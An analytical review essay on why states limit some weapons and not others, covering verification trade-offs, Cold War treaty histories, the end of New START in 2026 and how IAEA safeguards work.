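When a state's own intelligence is not good enough, the two sides need an open deal in which the monitored side gives access or information. Coe and Vaynman show that such a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would be in the same position as if it had never signed, because the other side would immediately see it arming and respond as it would have without a deal. Neither side would be worse off for having tried, and both would save money for as long as the deal lasted.

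In practice inspectors do learn other things, and the monitor may use them to attack or to arm more effectively. This adds a second requirement:

1 + *δM* − *k* + *δ*[*λW* + (1 − *λ*)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

*M* is what conflict would be worth to the monitor while its inspectors are in place. The arming state can always expel the inspectors and start building, so a deal has to be worth at least as much to it as doing that. The deal also has to be worth at least *M* to the monitor, which could otherwise exploit what its inspectors have learned. If these two minimums add up to more than there is to share, no deal can satisfy both sides.

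In the example with *W* at 9, the requirement becomes 6.165 + 0.9*M* ≤ 10, so *M* can be at most about 4.26. It was 4 without inspectors, so they can raise it by only about 0.26. Inspectors must also detect cheating slightly more reliably than satellites would have to, because the monitor now needs a larger share to stay in the deal, which leaves less to reward the other side. If the monitor's gain in a conflict equals the arming state's loss, inspectors who raise *M* to its limit must detect cheating with a probability of about 0.48 rather than 0.42.

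The trade-off is more severe for some weapons than for others. A ban on making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, requires inspectors to visit a small number of large plants. A ban on turning existing material into bombs is much harder to check because the work is small in scale, resembles ordinary explosives testing and could take place on many military bases. The trade-off also depends on the country, because inspections reveal less new information in a state with a free press and privately owned factories than in one where the army runs the factories and the government hides the condition of the army and the factories.

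### The failed freeze and SALT I

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on the naval and disarmament talks between the world wars, on the Cold War and on Iraq. They estimate that the arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

In the 1920s and 1930s, governments signed treaties limiting their navies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could easily count them. The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly be mobilized for war. Inspectors could have checked such limits, but the British Admiralty feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Japan and Italy built cruisers larger than they had announced, which shows the weakness of relying on spies. The Admiralty had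 expected to miss such small violations and thought they would matter little.

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive on-site inspections. Moscow refused. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials privately disliked the idea too, because Soviet inspectors might learn about US warheads and the devices that helped them get past defences. But without inspectors, Washington could not reliably check a freeze.

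Eight years later the two governments signed SALT I without any inspections. Better satellites had made an agreement possible. By then American satellites could reliably count silos and submarines, but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers.

The Soviet Union might have rejected the 1964 freeze and accepted SALT I even if satellites had not improved. In 1964 it had fewer weapons than the United States, and a freeze would have preserved the American lead. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge this in a footnote. By the time of SALT I, the Soviet Union had largely caught up.

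### Two rounds of INF talks

The missiles in the INF talks were small and sat on launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify limits on them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at nearly any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused because it expected the inspectors to study weapons that the treaty would not cover.

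As a treaty came closer, American officials realised they did not want these inspections either, because Soviet inspectors could have learned about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Officials nicknamed the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all.

The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced a narrower plan. One difficulty was that a Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages and looked alike from outside. Opening every canister that left the factory would have told the Americans a great deal about the SS-25. American engineers instead designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the closed canister, which was enough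 to tell the missiles apart but revealed little else. Each side accepted monitoring at the gates of one of its factories, along with inspections of missile bases and of the missiles' destruction. These measures would end after a set period, and each side would then rely on its own intelligence.

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about conventional forces in Europe, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political leaders outvoted him. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, more access than Washington wanted, although Coe and Vaynman think some of these offers were bluffs.

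Coe and Vaynman conclude that the trade-off had become mild, because Soviet leaders now believed that inspections would embarrass their generals without changing the balance of power. But Akhromeyev feared inspections for much the same reason as the British Admiralty, which also wanted to hide how weak its forces were. Coe and Vaynman count the trade-off in the British case as severe. One difference is that the British opponents of inspection won the argument at home, while Akhromeyev lost. If we can judge how severe the trade-off was only by whether a government accepted inspectors, the theory is hard to test.

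### Inspectors in Iraq, 1990–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors went to Iraq to make sure it gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States could not rely on its own intelligence. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and it concealed most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

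American investigators found after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it had kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was protecting his own life rather than hidden weapons. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these.

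There is good evidence about Saddam's motives, including captured recordings of him and his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. The claim that war would have been avoided without the trade-off is more doubtful. It depends on Washington being willing to leave a disarmed Saddam in power, yet the inspections were dangerous to him largely because Washington was trying to remove him. The case also does not fit the model, in which each side knows how much openness would harm the other. American officials mostly did not know, and they took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide.

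In principle, international inspectors can avoid the trade-off by reporting whether a state is complying and keeping everything else confidential. Iraq shows that this works only if the inspected state believes the inspectors can keep its enemy's spies out.

### What the technology allows

Predicting which weapons will be hard to limit requires more than the trade-off. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to predict this from two features of a technology. Almost every military technology also has civilian uses, but they argue that the degree and kind of overlap between military and civilian uses matter more than whether there is any.

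Distinguishability is how easily inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the object looks like, how people build it, where they keep it and how quickly they could convert a civilian version. When military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors need more information to detect cheating. Integration is how widely a state uses a technology across its armed forces and civilian economy. The more widely a state uses it, the more of its other secrets inspectors might see.

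Vaynman and Volpe apply these measures to 24 technologies. They count some more than once because those technologies changed over time, which gives 29 cases.

| Military and civilian versions | Range of uses | Prospects for limits | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Best | Long-range missiles since 1970; satellites until 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Modest, usually with intrusive inspections | Nuclear technology; chemical weapons |
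| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Modest, with national intelligence or restricted inspections | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Worst | Cyber weapons; drones since 2006; satellites since 1970; biotechnology since 1953 |

Weapons that are hard to identify may still be possible to limit if inspectors can check for them without learning much about a country's other defences. The same enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so a ban on spreading nuclear weapons needs inspectors. But nuclear plants are separate from most of a country's other military and industrial activity, so inspectors learn little there about its army or air force. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal civilian nuclear technology, but they did not raise any wider risk to the country's defences.

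Space weapons became harder to limit as satellites took on more uses. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what each Soviet one was for. By the late 1970s they supported ordinary military operations and a growing commercial market, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one. In the talks on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet side repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the list of banned systems. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but could not find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting spacecraft could expose too much sensitive information.

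Vaynman and Volpe argue that those talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, though many historians would blame their failure on the collapse of relations after the invasion. Vaynman and Volpe also note that the same two governments signed SALT II in June 1979. Because politics between them was the same in both negotiations, this is some of the best evidence that technology has an effect of its own.

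They also have their own explanation for the failed freeze of 1964. The Soviet Union then used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and space flights, so a freeze would have required inspections of the space programme too. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets flew from large, well-known centres. On this account, better satellites mattered less than missiles becoming easier to recognise. Soviet numbers, American satellites and the missiles' appearance all changed between 1964 and 1972, so we cannot tell from the comparison which change mattered most.

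Only five of the 29 cases are in the group with the worst prospects, and one of those, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention in their favour because states have no good way to verify it. That is reasonable if their theory is about agreements that states can check, but then the theory does not explain why states signed this one. Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to belong to the same group.

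### When doubt helps

Technology changes slowly, but rivals can fail to agree on a weapon for years and then sign a treaty within months. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that arms control agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country makes others less sure what it will do. She counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states.

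She uses "uncertainty" to mean how unsure an observer is whether a rival is strongly or weakly tempted to cheat. An observer who puts the chance of strong temptation at 90 percent or 10 percent is fairly certain, and uncertainty is greatest at 50 percent. A new leader or a wave of protests can move that estimate towards 50 percent from either direction, even if nobody knows yet whether the change is for the better.

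The effect depends on how much a state already trusted its rival. States that used to trust each other's informal restraint may now want a written agreement, but light monitoring is enough. Vaynman calls this hedging. States that were sure their rival would cheat may decide that a deal is now worth trying, but only with intrusive inspections. She calls this risking.

The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main example of risking. In September 1987, three months before the signing, Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in Miami and argued over whether the new leaders in Moscow meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's political troubles, including the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman (2014) tested the argument in her Harvard dissertation of the same title, using agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. She found that leadership changes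 and public unrest each made an agreement more likely.

Political change helps explain when rivals reach agreements and how closely they monitor them, but it is less useful for explaining which weapons they choose to limit. Governments change far more often than they sign arms treaties, so a treaty is only somewhat more likely after political upheaval, and still unlikely. In the INF talks, it is also hard to separate the effect of political change from that of inspections becoming less of a security concern, because Mikhail Gorbachev's new leadership decided that Soviet secrets were not worth protecting.

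### Limits that favour one side

All of these explanations assume that rivals would like to limit their weapons if they could safely check compliance. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, points out that they may want something else, and distinguishes three purposes. Some people want disarmament because they blame war on the arms industry and the culture around it. Others want stability, so they try to limit weapons that reward whoever strikes first. Others want an advantage over a dangerous rival.

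A state can gain an advantage by getting its rival to accept stricter limits, as the United States and Britain did when they held Japan to 60 percent of the warship strength allowed to each of them. It can also propose equal limits on a weapon that its rival is better at building. Maurer thinks this need not be cynical, because if aggressive states cause wars, agreements that keep them weaker may prevent some.

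Coe and Vaynman dispute the view that rivals leave a weapon unlimited when one of them expects to win the race. They argue that even a government that wants superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. A state that expects to stay ahead could agree to limits that preserve its lead and save the cost of the race.

That reply works only if the two sides roughly agree on who would win. In the invented example, the monitor expected to get 4 from a conflict and the arming state expected 5.5, out of a total of 10. If the monitor instead expects 4.6, their expectations add up to 10.1, and no division of 10 can satisfy both, even with perfect inspections. The model rules this out by assuming that both sides know what a conflict would bring, but real governments often do not, especially when a weapon is new.

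Vaynman and Volpe reply instead that the search for advantage cannot easily explain why talks fail when a limit would make both sides safer. Vaynman leaves the question open in her book, where she assumes that rivals can gain from restraint and asks only when they achieve it.

The search for stability might also explain which weapons states limit. Maurer describes the Washington Naval Treaty as an attempt to favour defence in the Pacific by limiting both battleships and fortified bases. But Coe and Vaynman found little sign in British and American records of the interwar talks that the search for stability had decided which weapons the treaties covered. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

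### Opposition at home

Many earlier scholars thought domestic politics was the main obstacle to arms control, particularly in the United States, where hawks and doves disagreed about how far to trust Moscow. Coe and Vaynman attribute this disagreement to the trade-off between monitoring and security. Hawks wanted closer monitoring because they thought Soviet cheating was more likely or more dangerous than doves did. If inspections had carried no risk to security, both countries could have accepted as many as the most suspicious hawk demanded.

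Vaynman and Volpe give politics a larger role. They suggest that it may matter a great deal for weapons that are easy to monitor, but much less for those with no acceptable means of monitoring.

The argument about hawks assumes that they would support a limit if the inspections satisfied them. But some opponents dislike the limit itself, and they can often avoid it by asking for inspections that the other side is bound to refuse. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes did something similar during the Cold War, proposing inspections that it would not have considered safe on its own territory, confident that the Soviet Union would reject them and take the blame.

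## Why did the treaties between Washington and Moscow end?

Between 1972 and 2010, Washington and Moscow agreed to caps on weapon numbers, some of them with other states. None of these caps binds either country today. SALT II and START II never took effect. SALT I, START I and New START expired, and New START replaced SORT. Governments withdrew from the ABM, INF and CFE treaties.

### From launchers to warheads

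Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. One of them, SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Soviet Union kept about 1,600 launchers for land-based missiles and the United States kept 1,054. American negotiators could accept the gap because the United States had more bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and was ahead in fitting several warheads onto one missile.

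The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences. Its supporters reasoned that if one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through. The treaty allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, while the United States closed its only one, in North Dakota, in 1976.

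SALT II, signed in 1979, limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, a ceiling due to fall to 2,250. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the vote never took place. Both governments still said they would not undercut the treaty. In 1985 President Reagan, who had campaigned against it, retired a missile submarine to stay within its limits. The treaty would have expired at the end of that year even if ratified. In 1986 Reagan abandoned the policy of observing the limits, citing Soviet violations, and that November the United States exceeded one of them by fitting cruise missiles to another bomber.

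START I was the first of these treaties to make deep cuts in long-range weapons. Under its counting rules, the United States had about 10,600 warheads in 1990 and the Soviet Union had about 10,300. The treaty allowed each side 6,000, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers, and both met the December 2001 deadline. The Defense Department called these the "largest arms control reductions in history", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

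In January 1993 George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which would have limited each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range warheads, but it never entered into force. SORT, also called the Moscow Treaty, followed in 2002. It required each side to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. It had no rules for counting the warheads and no inspections of its own.

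New START replaced it with three caps, which applied from February 2018. Each side could have 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The Federation of American Scientists explains that the last cap was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly fill.

### How the two sides checked New START

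New START combined declarations with spot checks. Twice a year, each government declared how many deployed warheads it had and how many were on the missiles at each base. It also had to notify the other side when a weapon moved or when it entered or left service. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, like a serial number, so each side could use these notices to track individual weapons.

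Under New START, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with weapons out of service. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the hosts at a missile base declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

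Suppose one missile in ten carries more warheads than declared, and inspectors choose missiles at random. Ten such checks in a year would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, chance of finding at least one of them. If only one missile in fifty carries extra warheads, the chance falls to about 18 percent. Such inspections are good at exposing large-scale cheating but could miss a small excess for years.

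Each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. A B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, but in peacetime American bombers carry none. A country with 1,490 warheads on its missiles and 60 bombers would therefore be at the limit of 1,550, even if it had 800 more bombs and cruise missiles in storage for those bombers.

El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* reports that the Federation of American Scientists puts American and Russian deployed warheads at about 1,800 each. Both figures exceed the old treaty cap, but they do not by themselves show a breach, because the estimate includes weapons kept at bomber bases, which the treaty did not count individually.

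### How much did the treaties shrink the arsenals?

The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 today, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. NTI says a series of treaties "facilitated" the fall. The US government has declassified figures for the American part of it, which are rounded here and exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

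| Year | US warheads | Treaty events that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 26,500 | SALT I and the ABM Treaty take effect |
| 1989 | 22,200 | Destruction of INF missiles under way |
| 1994 | 11,000 | START I takes effect in December |
| 2003 | 10,000 | SORT takes effect |
| 2009 | 5,100 | START I lapses |
| 2023 | 3,750 | Russia suspends New START |

The American stockpile halved between 1989 and 1994, before START I was in force. Much of that drop came from short-range weapons, which START I did not cover. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all of these from bases abroad and from its ships, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar promises. Between 1994 and 2003, while both sides were carrying out START I's cuts, the American stockpile fell by only about 1,000 warheads, because the treaty removed warheads from missiles and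 bombers but did not require either side to destroy them. The stockpile halved again under SORT, which also did not require warheads to be destroyed.

The treaties can therefore explain at most part of the fall, mainly the cuts in deployed long-range weapons and the 2,692 missiles destroyed under INF. New START's warhead cap also affected the two countries differently. When the treaty took effect in 2011, the United States declared 1,800 deployed warheads and had to remove at least 250. Russia declared 1,537, which was already under the limit, so the cap could only prevent an increase.

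The end of the Cold War probably did more to shrink the stockpiles than any single treaty, since it removed the reason for keeping thousands of short-range weapons in Europe. But inspections and data exchanges may have made it easier for each government to cut its arsenal without fearing that the other was secretly keeping its weapons. Stockpile figures don't measure this effect.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the end of the ABM Treaty

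A nationwide missile defence would need very large radars, which take years to build. The ABM Treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory.

The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it was almost certainly a violation. In 1987 the Soviet government let American congressmen visit the unfinished building. It agreed in September 1989 to tear the radar down, and a month later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had broken the treaty. Later accounts suggest that Soviet planners chose the site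 to avoid the higher cost of building in the far north, rather than to prepare a nationwide defence.

American intelligence discovered this breach before the radar was working, and Washington got the radar dismantled without leaving the treaty. But this took six years, and the Soviet Union gave way only after Gorbachev had decided to improve relations with the West.

The United States left the ABM Treaty more than a decade later for other reasons. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, arguing that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that had a few missiles. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. He signed SORT in May 2002, three weeks before the withdrawal took effect.

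### Russia's 9M729 missile and the end of INF

The INF Treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied that any such missile existed. After American officials identified it as the 9M729, Russia acknowledged the missile but said its range was 480 kilometres, just below the treaty's lower limit of 500.

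In 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how Washington thought Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty allowed tests of longer-range missiles from a fixed launcher if they were meant for ships or aircraft. He said Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. Each test could pass as legal, but together they produced a mobile missile with a banned range.

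The NATO allies endorsed the American finding in December 2018. Much of the evidence remains secret, so outsiders have had to rely on governments that saw it. Russia made its own accusations, mainly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. The United States denied this and left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

Washington had another reason to leave the INF Treaty besides Russian cheating. China had never been a party and had built large numbers of the missiles that the treaty banned. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 percent of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China were a party. Sixteen days after leaving, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

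### The CFE Treaty empties out

The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty of 1990 gave NATO and the Warsaw Pact equal limits on five kinds of weapons, including 20,000 tanks each. Its members eventually removed some 70,000 pieces of equipment from service. But the Warsaw Pact dissolved within eight months of the signing, and some of its former members began joining NATO in 1999, so equal limits for two blocs no longer made sense.

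In 1999, the parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe agreed to replace its limits for each bloc with limits for each country. NATO members refused to ratify the new version until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised. Russia kept troops in both and complained that the Baltic states, which joined NATO in 2004, were not subject to any limits. Russia suspended the treaty in 2007, and from then on the treaty did not limit its army. The United States and its allies stopped sending Russia data on their forces in 2011, and Russia formally withdrew in 2023.

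### New START without inspectors

In the second half of 2022, the United States tried to restart the New START inspections that the pandemic had halted, and Russia refused. When Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023, he said Russia would return to it only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. He said Russia would still observe the treaty's caps.

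The U.S. State Department assessed whether Russia kept that promise and concluded "with high confidence" that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this assessment relied on national technical means.

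According to NTI, the State Department's last three reports before New START expired all said that the United States could not confirm whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit. Full inspections and data exchanges would have helped, but the department acknowledged that even these would have left some doubt about the exact number. It also concluded that Russia's noncompliance did not threaten American national security.

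### Since February 2026

On the day New START expired, President Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension. Six days later, Russian officials said they would keep to New START's limits as long as the United States did.

There is no public evidence that either side has exceeded the treaty's limits, but nobody outside Russia can verify its warhead count. In August 2026, six months after the treaty expired, Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, said he had no information that the United States had exceeded the limits. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported his remark and cited a source who said the two governments were not holding talks on the subject.

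A few months of apparent restraint may mean only that adding warheads takes time. The Federation of American Scientists estimates what each side could do:

| Force | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more warheads, some needing several years | About 400 more |
| Submarines | 400–500 more is realistic, over many months | 200–300 more |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available, the first within days or weeks | Hundreds, relatively quickly |

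Loading every available weapon could nearly double both countries' deployed forces. The federation thinks this is very unlikely, because it would be expensive and make each submarine less flexible, and considers a gradual increase more plausible. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million towards reopening submarine missile tubes that the United States had disabled to comply with New START. The work was to begin after 1 March 2026.

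Trump made nuclear arms control a main topic when he met Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats an older statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and says the three countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It sets no limits on weapons and no date for the dialogue. According to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

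The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well. But he said the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer, according to Kommersant's *Рябков*.

### Breach, China, technology or hostility?

Cheating explains the end of the INF Treaty better than the end of the others. The Soviet Union had admitted to the Krasnoyarsk violation long before Bush left the ABM Treaty. Russia's refusal to allow inspections weakened New START, but the treaty ended because its extended term ran out. The refusal may still have made Washington less willing to keep observing the limits informally. In a letter to the secretary of state three weeks before the treaty expired, Mast (2026), the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that Russia had "repeatedly and blatantly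 violated the treaty" while the treaty constrained the United States.

China's absence from these treaties influenced the American decisions to leave INF and to seek a different treaty in 2026. The Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile grew from the low 200s of warheads in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024 and will pass 1,000 by 2030. Some American planners therefore doubt that a force sized to deter Russia alone will be large enough. The forecast is uncertain, however, because El Cronista reports that SIPRI estimates China had about 620 warheads at the start of 2026 and had added only about 20 in the previous year. Reaching 1,000 by the end of 2030 would require adding about 76 a year. China says it will not join talks on limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. China's absence cannot explain why Russia suspended CFE in 2007 or New START in 2023.

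New technology clearly contributed to the end of the ABM Treaty, since the United States wanted defences that the treaty prohibited. The treaty's end may have had lasting effects, as Putin has said that Russia's newer delivery systems, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, are meant to counter American missile defences. New START covered neither of those two weapons, but it did cover Russia's new heavy missile and a hypersonic glide vehicle carried on a long-range missile, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Negotiators can therefore bring some new weapons under old limits. The 9M729, the missile at issue in the INF dispute, was a ground-launched cruise missile, a type of weapon that the treaty's negotiators knew well.

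Political hostility best explains New START's last three years. Russia linked its return to the treaty with the war in Ukraine, and in October 2026 Ryabkov still saw no basis for talks without clear improvements in American policy towards Russia, according to Interfax's *В МИД РФ указали на сигналы США о необходимости возобновления диалога*. During the Cold War, the two governments usually kept arms control apart from their other disputes, but Russia now refuses to do so. China also suspended its own nuclear talks with Washington in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

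Treaties can be signed and kept despite hostility, however. Nixon signed SALT I weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's main port. New START survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, and both sides met its limits four years later. Friendliness does not guarantee that a treaty will last either, since the United States left the ABM Treaty when relations with Russia were unusually good.

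The exits from ABM, INF and CFE are also alike in that each time a government wanted to do something the treaty prevented. The United States wanted missile defences and, later, its own intermediate-range missiles in Asia. Russia wanted a new missile and more freedom to move its army. New START fits this pattern less well, because both governments had planned their new weapons assuming its limits would continue. It might have lasted longer if they had been able to negotiate.

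### Is the United States better off without limits?

The strategist Colin Gray argued in his 1992 book *House of Cards* that arms control must fail. In his view, the hostility that makes countries want limits also stops them from agreeing on any that matter, and once the hostility fades they no longer need limits. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, takes up his argument for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours stronger nuclear forces. She concludes that the United States would probably be safer without the kind of arms control it has usually practised.

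Michaela Dodge complains mainly that authoritarian states often break the treaties that democracies obey. Elected leaders who have presented a treaty as a success are reluctant to tell voters that the other side is cheating, so violators rarely face serious consequences. She proposes that a "red team" of critics advise every American negotiating team, and that Congress ask in advance which violations are likely and how the government would respond.

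The record partly supports this. Russia faced few consequences for the 9M729 in the five years between the first public accusation and the American withdrawal. A sceptic could also read the State Department's finding that Russian noncompliance posed no threat as an example of the reluctance Dodge describes. But the United States sometimes pressed a complaint for years and succeeded, as it did over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

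Dodge also disputes that American restraint leads others to show restraint. She points out that Moscow greatly increased its warheads after the ABM Treaty limited American defences, and that it agreed to cut them in SORT after Bush had decided to leave the ABM Treaty. The dates are right, but the increase has another explanation. SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was adding them too. Russia's newer weapons may also be a delayed reaction to the American withdrawal, if Putin's account of their purpose is true.

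Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, argued for keeping the caps before the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 2026. According to Arms Control Today's summary of her testimony, she warned that Russia could "sprint ahead" if the United States ignored Russia's offer and began adding warheads. On this view, the cap restrains Russia while the United States is poorly placed to compete.

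Dodge agrees that the American position is weak. She writes that Russia is better able than the United States to produce new warheads, blames this partly on enthusiasm for arms control, and wants the United States to rebuild its factories. Gottemoeller is warning about the near term, when both countries would be loading warheads they already have. By the federation's estimates, the United States could add about as many warheads as Russia to missiles on land and probably more to missiles at sea. Russia could still move first if its crews and bases can do the work faster, but the federation does not estimate how quickly Russia could load its missiles.

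## Have treaties contained the spread and testing of nuclear weapons?

The caps on American and Russian weapons are gone, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is still in force after more than fifty years. Its non-nuclear members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they were promised that the five nuclear-weapon states would negotiate towards disarmament and that every party could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from countries that already had it.

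The treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology makes it hard to police, because the technology that produces reactor fuel can also produce material for bombs. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either is usually the hardest part of building one. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants, which usually use fast-spinning centrifuges, raise that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power stations or about 90 percent for a bomb. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it chemically.

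The NPT does not ban plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. A member can therefore lawfully build almost everything it needs to make bomb material, as long as it allows inspections, and then leave the treaty on three months' notice.

### How safeguards work

Each non-nuclear member of the NPT must sign an agreement that lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its civilian nuclear material. These checks are called "safeguards". The country then declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of every plant that handles it. Under the current rule, a government must submit design information for a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The older rule required this only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant might be almost finished. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that, among countries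 with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement, only Iran does not apply the current rule.

Material accounting works much like stocktaking in a shop. The operator takes the amount present at the last count, adds what has arrived, subtracts what has left, and compares the result with what is there. Inspectors check the books and measure some of the material themselves. The method works well for reactor fuel, which comes in large assemblies that are easy to count, but less well for powders and liquids, which have to be measured, always with some error. If a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs.

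The IAEA bases such comparisons on a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for a country to make one bomb, allowing for production losses. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to at least 20 percent). An experienced designer can use less, and the Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg of plutonium. The agency also sets itself a deadline for detecting that a significant quantity has gone missing. For highly enriched uranium, it is one month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

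Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, so inspectors do not have to remeasure its contents on every visit. If they lose access for long, though, they cannot be sure the material is still where they last saw it. In November 2025 the IAEA told its members that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the material at Iran's bombed sites, PBS reported.

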